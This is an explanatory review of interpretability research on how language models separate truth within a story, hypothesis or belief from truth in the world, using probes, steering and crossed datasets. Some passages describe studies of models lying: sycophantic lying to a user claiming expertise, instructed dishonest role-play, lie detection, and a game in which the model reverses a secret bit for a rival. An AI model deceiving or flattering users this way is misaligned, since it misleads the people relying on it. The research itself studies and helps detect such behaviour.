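# How language models represent truth in a story, a hypothesis or someone's beliefs, and truth in the world

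## Truth in a story, truth in the world, and how activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It learns from encyclopedias, novels, conjectures, jokes and reports of other people's mistakes, so the sentences it learns from are true by different standards. If a user gives a capable model a short story in which engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and asks where the tower is, the model answers Rome for the story and Paris for reality. These answers don't show how the network's internal activity keeps the two locations apart, if it does, or whether the fictional location can affect the model's answers about the real world. Most research on the mechanism uses open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, because the methods need access to a network's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

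A frame is the standpoint from which someone assesses a sentence, which can be reality, a story, a hypothesis, a past time, or an agent's beliefs. Truth in a frame is whether the sentence holds according to that story, hypothesis or believer, while world truth is whether it holds in reality. In a story that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is true in the story but false in the world. Philosophers of fiction often state the frame explicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fiction, David Lewis read such a sentence as short for "In the story, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which is true in the world.

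More is true in a story than its text states. The text may never mention Italy, yet in the story the tower is in Italy, because readers fill in background facts that the story does not overrule. On Lewis's first analysis, a sentence is true in a fiction if it would have been true had someone told the story as known fact, with the rest of reality changed as little as possible. Most sentences are either true in both the story and the world or false in both (Paris is still the capital of France), so a researcher designing an experiment has to look for the ones that differ. Some sentences are neither true nor false in the story. If the text doesn't say which bank of the Tiber the tower stands on, the story leaves that open, while in the world any sentence placing the tower beside the Tiber is false.

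Formal semantics treats stories, beliefs, past times and hypotheticals separately because they license different inferences. For example, a tourist who has never heard the Eiffel Tower called the Iron Lady may believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without believing that the Iron Lady is. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead treated all these contexts as one operation, which opens a partial "mental space" and places values in it. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ask whether a language model uses separate mechanisms for them or a single one.

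World truth also differs from what the model takes to be true. For example, the model may have learned a wrong figure for the tower's height in training. Researchers infer what a model takes to be true from its sincere answers, which are those it gives when asked for the facts without any pretence in the prompt.

Quarantine means keeping content that was only supposed or pretended from affecting what the model sincerely asserts or reasons from. The term comes from work on human imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of a child at a make-believe tea party who does not expect the "spilled" tea to wet the real table. When imagined content spreads into real attitudes or behaviour, the entry calls it contagion, as when someone who has imagined a tiger in the kitchen hesitates at the door. A model shows contagion if, after reading the Rome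 story, it helps plan a real holiday and puts the tower on a walking tour of Rome. It might do this even if it answers "Paris" when asked directly where the tower is, so a correct answer to that question does not rule out contagion.

Quarantine is hard partly because pretending is useful only if people can reason about the pretended content in the ordinary way. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) describes the view that belief and imagination share a "single code", so that the same mental processes draw inferences from both. The psychologist Alan Leslie added a "decoupler" that keeps pretended content separate during inference. The same design problem arises for a network. It should infer from the story that a visitor to the tower needs a ticket to Rome, but it should not act on that conclusion outside the story.

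### The residual stream and the linear probe

In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all the models at issue, each token has a running vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token i at layer l as

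h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h is the vector, a is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the contribution of a small feed-forward network that works on the token's own vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. The vector can hold different kinds of information at once in different subspaces, which are sets of directions within the larger space.

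In the running example, "Paris" comes from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while "Rome" comes from the prompt, and attention has to carry it forward. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a passage states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and reveals a line later that this is the opening of a novel, the vectors over the opening sentence cannot contain that information, which can enter only at later tokens.

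A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors, or activations, to predict a label. For truth it has the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. p is about 0.88 when w·h + b is 2 and about 0.12 when it is −2. To build the probe, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements, records h at one layer and one token (often the full stop), and fits w and b by logistic regression, without changing the model. The probe's only input is h, not the text. If it sorts new statements correctly, true and false ones lie on different sides of a flat boundary in activation space, and w gives a truth direction.

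A cheaper way to get a direction is to subtract averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue for this difference of means on geometrical grounds. Suppose the activations also vary with some other feature, such as topic, whose direction partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, so it tilts w to cancel the interference, and w no longer points along truth. The difference of means keeps pointing from the average false statement to the average true one. It has its own weakness: any feature that happens to be more common among the true statements gets into θ as well.

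The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. With two true and two false statements there are four such pairs, and a probe that ranks three of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score well below 0.5 means the probe separates the classes but ranks them backwards. For example, if every sentence in a set has opposite truth labels in the story and in the world, a probe that scores 0.1 against the world labels scores 0.9 against the story labels.

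A probe's reading depends on which label the probe learned, and ordinary training data cannot settle that, because "true in the active frame" and "true in the world" give the same label for factual statements outside a story. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates this problem with a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit that the model should report truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either one.

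Logical consistency also doesn't help much in distinguishing truth in a story from truth in the world. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that many properties besides truth behave coherently under negation and conjunction, such as being true in some other possible world. A consistent story about a tower in Rome describes a set of such worlds. A probe could therefore treat "The tower is in Rome" and "The tower is not in Rome" as opposites, as it should, and still be tracking truth in the story.

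### From decoding to causal tests

Even a probe trained on the right label shows only that the information is present in the activations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so the probe can succeed whether or not the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which probes decoded a property well above chance although it was random noise with respect to the model's task. Similarly, the word "Rome" in a prompt will leave traces in many later vectors whether or not they affect the answer. The probe may also do the learning itself, since a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise a small dataset. One check that Belinkov describes is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. This guards against memorising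 but doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction v to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv. Marks and Tegmark, for example, show the model a false statement, add the truth direction, and check whether the model now labels the statement TRUE. They measure the effect on D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

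effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A value of zero means the shift had no effect, and a value of one means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A large enough shift in almost any direction disturbs a network, so careful researchers also test shifts of the same length in random directions.

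Steering can give a vector a value that no real text would produce. An interchange intervention partly avoids this by using activations that the model produced itself. A researcher runs the model on the Rome story and on a second text, such as the same story with Madrid in place of Rome. The researcher then reruns the Rome story and replaces the vector at one layer and token with the one from the Madrid run. If the model answers "Madrid", the copied vector carried the location that the answer depends on. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal version, in which the experimenter sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input.

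Copying a whole vector moves everything in it, so the sharper experiments copy only a subspace:

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

The columns of R are a few perpendicular directions of unit length, and the exchange leaves everything outside their span unchanged. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), keeps the model frozen and uses gradient descent to find the R whose subspace, when exchanged, most reliably has the predicted effect. However, the search may find an exchange that has this effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They restrict the search to linear subspaces, score the result on items not used in the search, and compare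 it with random subspaces.

### Three hypotheses

With these tools, we can make the question about the tower more definite by asking what information the model's activations contain when it processes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" inside the story.

A model might have a single truth signal that follows whichever frame is active. Inside the story, the Rome sentence would then score as true and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as false, so a probe trained on plain facts would rank the disputed sentences in the opposite order to their truth in the world. No probe, however it was trained, should recover truth in the world from that signal at the same moment. Steering along the signal should change the model's answer in whichever frame is active. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect such a signal. It proposes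 that models learn to separate true from false because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so the distinction helps predict the text ahead. Inside a novel, though, agreement with the novel is what helps predict the next sentence. With only this signal, quarantine would depend entirely on the signal switching back when the story ends.

Or there may be two separate signals, one for truth in the frame and one for truth in the world. The Rome sentence would then score high on the story direction and low on the world direction. A probe trained on plain facts might have learned either direction or a blend, so its readings inside the story could be right, reversed or near chance, and no single outcome would refute the hypothesis. A better test would use statements that cover all four combinations of true and false in the story and in the world, and check whether both labels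 can be decoded from the same vector. If the signals are separate, pushing activations along the story direction should also change the model's answers about the story but not its answer about the real tower.

In their two papers, Steele and colleagues propose instead that the network stores values and selects among them. A low-dimensional subspace, the value slot, holds an attributed value such as "Rome". Another low-dimensional subspace, the router, sits at the question's position and selects which frame's value the model reads out. On this account, reality is one of these frames, and the network doesn't need a stored judgment of whether the Rome sentence is true or false. Both "Rome" and "Paris" should be recoverable when the model answers, and the selection should depend on the wording of the question.

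The selector hypothesis also makes a prediction that the other two do not. A second story could move Big Ben from London to Oslo, followed by a question about where Big Ben really is. If only the router's part of the activations is copied from that question into the question of where the Eiffel Tower stands in the Rome story, the answer should switch to Paris. If it switches to London, the copied subspace carried a value and was not a pure selector. In existing tests of this idea, Steele and colleagues mostly use sentences about the colours of everyday objects, in which the prompt supplies both the real colour and the believed or imagined one. The tower's real location comes from training, however, and a mechanism that selects between two stated colours may not work the same way when one candidate is a remembered fact.

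All three hypotheses predict the same answers to ordinary questions, Rome for the story and Paris for the world, so such questions can't distinguish them. The hypotheses are also not strictly exclusive. A network could store a true-or-false judgment of each sentence at its full stop and still choose between stored locations when asked a question. A probe at the full stop and an intervention at the question would then each reveal a different part of the mechanism.

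## Truth directions and what negation does to them

If a model has a single truth signal that follows the active frame, researchers should at least be able to find it for plain facts, and it should still work when the topic or wording changes. Since 2022, several groups have reported directions in activation space that separate true sentences from false ones. Negation has been a hard test for these directions, because one learned from sentences without "not" can score false negated sentences as truer than true ones.

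### Finding a direction with and without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", of which exactly one is right. The most obvious difference between the two is the answer word itself. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

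loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, this probe reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which side of the boundary means "true", so the researchers used whichever assignment scored better on the test set. They also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but that of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the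 same model was 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it, so the right answer could still be recovered from the activations when the model gave the wrong one.

Truth in a story would satisfy this loss as well as truth in the world does, and other prominent features could satisfy it too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference might not be knowledge.

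Marks and Tegmark used labels and kept the statements simple: which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, which of two numbers is larger. They also wrote negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". To find out where a model might store truth, they gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, or at the final token, where the answer forms. They thought the end of the statement was the most likely of these to hold the truth of the whole statement. At the full stop, in layer 15, true and false statements separated along the two directions in which the activations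 vary most, which the researchers had computed without the labels.

Negated sentences help test whether such a direction registers only how probable the text is, because they often make the true continuation the improbable one. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark trained a separate probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe separated true from false statements well on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. So the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. It could still be "commonly believed" rather than "true", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, since their statements are all uncontroversial.

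Their steering results are harder to interpret. On their scale, where 1 is a full switch from false to true, the difference-of-means direction from the city sentences had an effect of 0.77 on LLaMA-2-13B's verdicts about Spanish words. The logistic regression direction from the same data had an effect of only 0.13. Adding negated city sentences to the training data raised the difference-of-means effect to 0.85. But the direction learned from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it classifies truth poorly. This may be because probability and truth nearly coincide in the test sentences. A large steering effect alone therefore does not show that a direction represents truth.

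### A second dimension for "not"

Marks and Tegmark noticed that the direction separating true from false city sentences did not always match the direction separating true from false negations of those sentences. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions were opposite in the early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents both truth and a "close association" between the things named, such as Beijing and China. These two features go together in sentences without a negation, but "Beijing is not in China" is false even though the names are closely associated.

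Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave this a simple geometry. They were trying to explain why classifiers trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, a failure that Levinstein and Herrmann had reported in 2023. Once the averages are subtracted, their account of an activation is roughly

h = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a second direction, along which true and false change places when the sentence contains "not". For sentences like these, the product τ·p is +1 exactly when the two names belong together, so t_P behaves like the association feature that Marks and Tegmark described.

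Suppose, for example, that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). Four sentences about the Eiffel Tower then have these positions:

| Sentence | World truth | Position | Score, probe from affirmative sentences | Score, probe from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| The tower is in Rome | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| The tower is not in Rome | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
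| The tower is not in Paris | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It ranks the true sentence above the false one in the affirmative pair (AUROC 1) but below it in the negated pair (AUROC 0). If the probe is trained on all four sentences, the second coordinate averages out and the direction becomes (2, 0), which gives true sentences positive scores and false sentences negative scores.

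The reversal happens only when t_P is longer than t_G. If t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 1), the probe trained on affirmative sentences has the direction (4, 2). It gives the true negated sentence a score of 6 and the false one −6, so it transfers without any negated training data. If the two vectors have equal lengths, it gives both sentences a score of zero. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth axes for affirmative and negated sentences were opposite, perpendicular or aligned at different depths. This would happen if t_G grew relative to t_P from layer to layer.

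Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this growth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on affirmative city sentences had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 0.33 of the variance. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and the same kind of probe worked well on negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of processing rather than a fixed property of how models encode truth. Separating the two directions is useful in practice either way, since Bürger and colleagues report that a linear classifier detected lies with 93.8% accuracy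 across 52 realistic scenarios where the model itself produced the falsehoods.

The size of the model seems to matter too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, not in the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. They also read each model at a single layer, which for the 8-billion-parameter models was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. Some of the failures in those models may therefore reflect the choice of layer. A control experiment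 rules out that the probes create the structure. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, AUROC on sentences about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Negation also complicates the study of frames. A story that moves the Eiffel Tower is likely to include negated sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is no longer in Paris", and a probe may rank false ones above true ones because of the negation. A reversed probe reading inside a story is therefore evidence about the frame only if the researcher has balanced affirmative and negated sentences.

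### Why a model would learn to separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues use a toy world to show how a truth direction could arise because true statements tend to appear near other true ones. Every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "Eiffel Tower, Paris, Big Ben, London". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

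With ρ = 0.8 and 20 possible attributes, a network that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. But if the first pair reads "Eiffel Tower, Rome", the text must be of the random kind, and the probability of "London" drops to 1/20. A network therefore predicts better if it carries forward one bit recording whether the first pair was right. As the number of attributes grows, the reduction in expected loss approaches the entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

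The one-layer transformer computes this bit by cancellation. At the second subject, attention averages the contributions of the first subject and its attribute. The network gives subjects and their memorised attributes nearly opposite vectors, so "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" mostly cancel out, while "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" leave a larger remainder. A normalisation step then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. The smaller the remainder, the more this step magnifies the rest of the vector, including the part that predicts "London", so the network predicts "London" more confidently after a true pair than after a false one. True and false texts become linearly separable only after the rescaling.

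In a version with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Small standard transformers went through the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on factual sentences in English.

They then tested the idea in Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences before the test sentence, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. They also computed the average activation of true sentences minus that of false ones at layer 11, and added three times this difference to every token's activation at that layer. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This fits the proposal that the truth direction helps to lower the model's confidence when the surrounding text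 is false. However, the experiment covers only one kind of fact, and Marks and Tegmark's result with likely and unlikely text is a reason for caution about this kind of steering.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every event. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. However, labels of this kind mark events that the article presents as not having happened. An accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would count, so the result is evidence that denials cluster, more than that false assertions do.

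The account predicts that a model processing a text full of falsehoods will rely less on all its memorized facts, including ones the text never mentions. Several pages into a novel that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should be a little less likely to continue "Big Ben is in" with "London". The toy model does not explain how a language model could represent the tower as being in Rome within the story. The toy model's false attributes are random, so the network can learn only to rely less on memory, whereas a novel's departures from fact are consistent and support further inferences. The toy signal also compares a statement with memory, so it would mark "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as a mismatch however often the novel repeated it. A signal that tracks truth within the story would need some additional mechanism.

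False statements earlier in a prompt also seem to affect what a model writes next more than how a probe classifies a given statement. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B exam questions preceded by five worked examples, and in one condition the last three examples had wrong answers. Their probes classified the final answer almost exactly as well as when all five examples were correct. Burns and colleagues' result with UnifiedQA also supports this. In both experiments the false material was about other questions, so the results don't show what happens when a premise supports or contradicts the statement being tested, which would be a reason to classify it differently.

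### How far one direction reaches

Early probes often failed outside their training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82% on held-out questions from the same set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets at once raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) argues that the truth directions for different tasks are close to perpendicular.

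Part of the difficulty is that judging a statement can take more than recalling a fact. Bao and colleagues' probes transferred from single statements to pairs joined by "and", but less well, on several topics, to pairs joined by "or". Transfer was harder for statements that require counting. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so some of the information was present, but along a different direction. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

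The wording around a statement can change its truth direction even when it adds no information. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction in the early and middle layers became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. A probe trained on bare statements can therefore fail inside a story just because the format has changed, however the model represents truth in fiction.

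Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the findings for and against a general direction. They propose that a model has many truth directions at once, some shared by all kinds of truth, some shared by a few and some specific to one. When a probe fails to transfer, it may have found a mixture of these, and a general direction can still exist. Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and statements of five kinds:

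- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides;
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils;
- logical, such as that implication is transitive;
- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical, such as giving a jury correct information, which counts as the "true" case.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Those trained on any of the five ordinary kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on two kinds of lying. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as the lies, because they break the instruction. Against those labels, a probe that kept tracking the facts would score near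 0 and one that tracked what the pretended speaker ought to say would score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest data scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which means it partly reversed the ranking of true and false statements.

Yet a single probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, so at least one broadly shared direction exists. Ying and colleagues also address the finding that directions are nearly perpendicular. They compare two probes with a similarity measure that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary a lot. It accounts for 98% of the variation in how well probes transfer, against 56% for the ordinary angle between them. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. But the measure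 does explain how two directions can be almost perpendicular in a space of 8,192 dimensions and still sort sentences the same way.

Some of this geometry comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

The model may not use the general direction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Ying and colleagues steered along several directions and measured the log-probability margin by which the model favoured correct answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased this margin by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects were small, and they changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.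 Still, they are a reason not to assume that the direction that classifies best also controls sincere answers.

The fictional statements bear most directly on frames. No real hobbit carried a ring, but a probe trained on empirical facts scores the sentence about Frodo above its false variants, so it isn't tracking literal world truth. It could be tracking truth within whichever frame a sentence evokes, as the single-signal hypothesis proposes, or agreement with what most texts assert, which would separate true from false statements equally well for Frodo and for boiling water. There is also some sign of separate signals. After removing the directions that several kinds of truth shared, Ying and colleagues still found directions that classified fictional statements well but the other kinds at close to chance. These may partly reflect quirks of the dataset, since another language model, Gemini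 3 Pro, wrote the statements. World truth hardly varies across sentences about invented characters and events, so testing a probe on them can't show that it tracks the world instead of the story.

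## Probing datasets in which the two kinds of truth disagree

To tell whether a probe detects truth in a story or truth in the world, researchers need a crossed dataset, in which the two vary independently. It uses stories that change some of the facts about real things. Without such data, a probe's score may depend more on which sentences the researcher chose than on what the model represents.

### Four kinds of sentence

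In the story that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "The tower is in Europe" is true in both the story and the world, and "The tower is in Madrid" is false in both. "The tower is in Rome" is true only in the story, and "The tower is in Paris" only in the world. Let s be +1 for a sentence that is true in the story and −1 for one that is false there, and let t be the same for the world. Suppose a probe's score is

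score = a·s + b·t

Here a is how strongly the probe responds to the story, and b is how strongly it responds to the world. The table gives illustrative scores for three imaginary probes.

| Sentence | s | t | Score | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Europe | +1 | +1 | a + b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The tower is in Madrid | −1 | −1 | −a − b | −2 | −2 | −2 |
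| The tower is in Rome | +1 | −1 | a − b | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| The tower is in Paris | −1 | +1 | b − a | −2 | 2 | 0 |

All three probes give the same scores to the sentences about Europe and Madrid, as would any probe whose a and b add up to 2. A researcher who tests only sentences with s = t can therefore work out a + b, but not a and b separately. The Rome sentence's score is a − b, so half the sum of the Europe and Rome scores is a, and half their difference is b.

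The disputed sentences are not enough by themselves either. A probe with a = 0 and b = −2 scores sentences that are false in the world above true ones, whatever the story says, yet it gives Rome and Paris the same scores as a probe that depends only on the story. Real scores may also contain a term c·s·t, which shifts all the disputed sentences together. This could happen if, for instance, the model is less certain wherever the story departs from fact. The average scores of the four kinds of sentence are just enough to work out a, b, c and a constant.

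Pooling the four kinds of sentence can hide the fact that a probe mixes the two kinds of truth. The probe with a = b = 1 has an AUROC of 0.875 against both the story labels and the world labels, so a researcher who checked only one set of labels might think it was a good probe for that kind of truth. It performs at chance on the Rome and Paris sentences alone.

Besides using stories, researchers have made the labels disagree by telling a model that it is "opposite day", by having it speak as a historical figure with outdated beliefs, and by writing scenes in which a character is wrong about an object's colour.

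### Characters who give wrong answers

Early experiments of this kind were aimed at methods that look for a model's knowledge without truth labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues that fits a probe to pairs of opposite answers. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimise its loss. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis at all, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

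loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training will find it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for all the unsupervised methods. Two of them sorted the prompts by the random word, and contrast-consistent search did so in many runs.

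Farquhar and colleagues next inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, so Alice's opinion was independent of the review's sentiment and all four combinations of the two occurred. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. Logistic regression trained on the correct sentiment labels still worked, so the information about the review was still present. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the unsupervised probes may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the answer word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion.

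A further experiment is less open to this explanation, because Alice never comments on the text being classified. In the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. On such texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

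In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one of their twelve datasets, Bob judges a city to be in the northern hemisphere if and only if it is east of Greenwich. He is right about Berlin and Buenos Aires, but wrongly places Sydney in the northern hemisphere and New York in the southern, so this rule also yields all four combinations of actual truth and truth according to Bob.

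They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output coincide, and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe could have learned either one. To score the outcome, they used

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. So the probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's. Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

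### A secret bit and two audiences

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, shows how large the error can be when a probe's training data contain no disagreement. In the secret-bit game, where the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, the system prompt might state that an access flag is 1. The user asks for the flag and supplies a code such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu drew new letters for every trial and recorded four labels, which take these values in the example:

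| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | the model's actual answer, as a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Truth corresponds to t in the algebra above and action to s. With an ally they are always equal, so a truth probe trained on ally trials is also an action probe. With a rival they are always opposite. Take any two rival trials with different secret bits. If the probe ranks them correctly by truth, it ranks them incorrectly by action, and the reverse. For a probe trained on ally trials and scored on rival trials, this gives

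AUROC against action = 1 − AUROC against truth

Jayabahu confirmed the identity on 751 combinations of model run and layer. This only checked the code, since the identity follows from the labels and holds whatever the model does.

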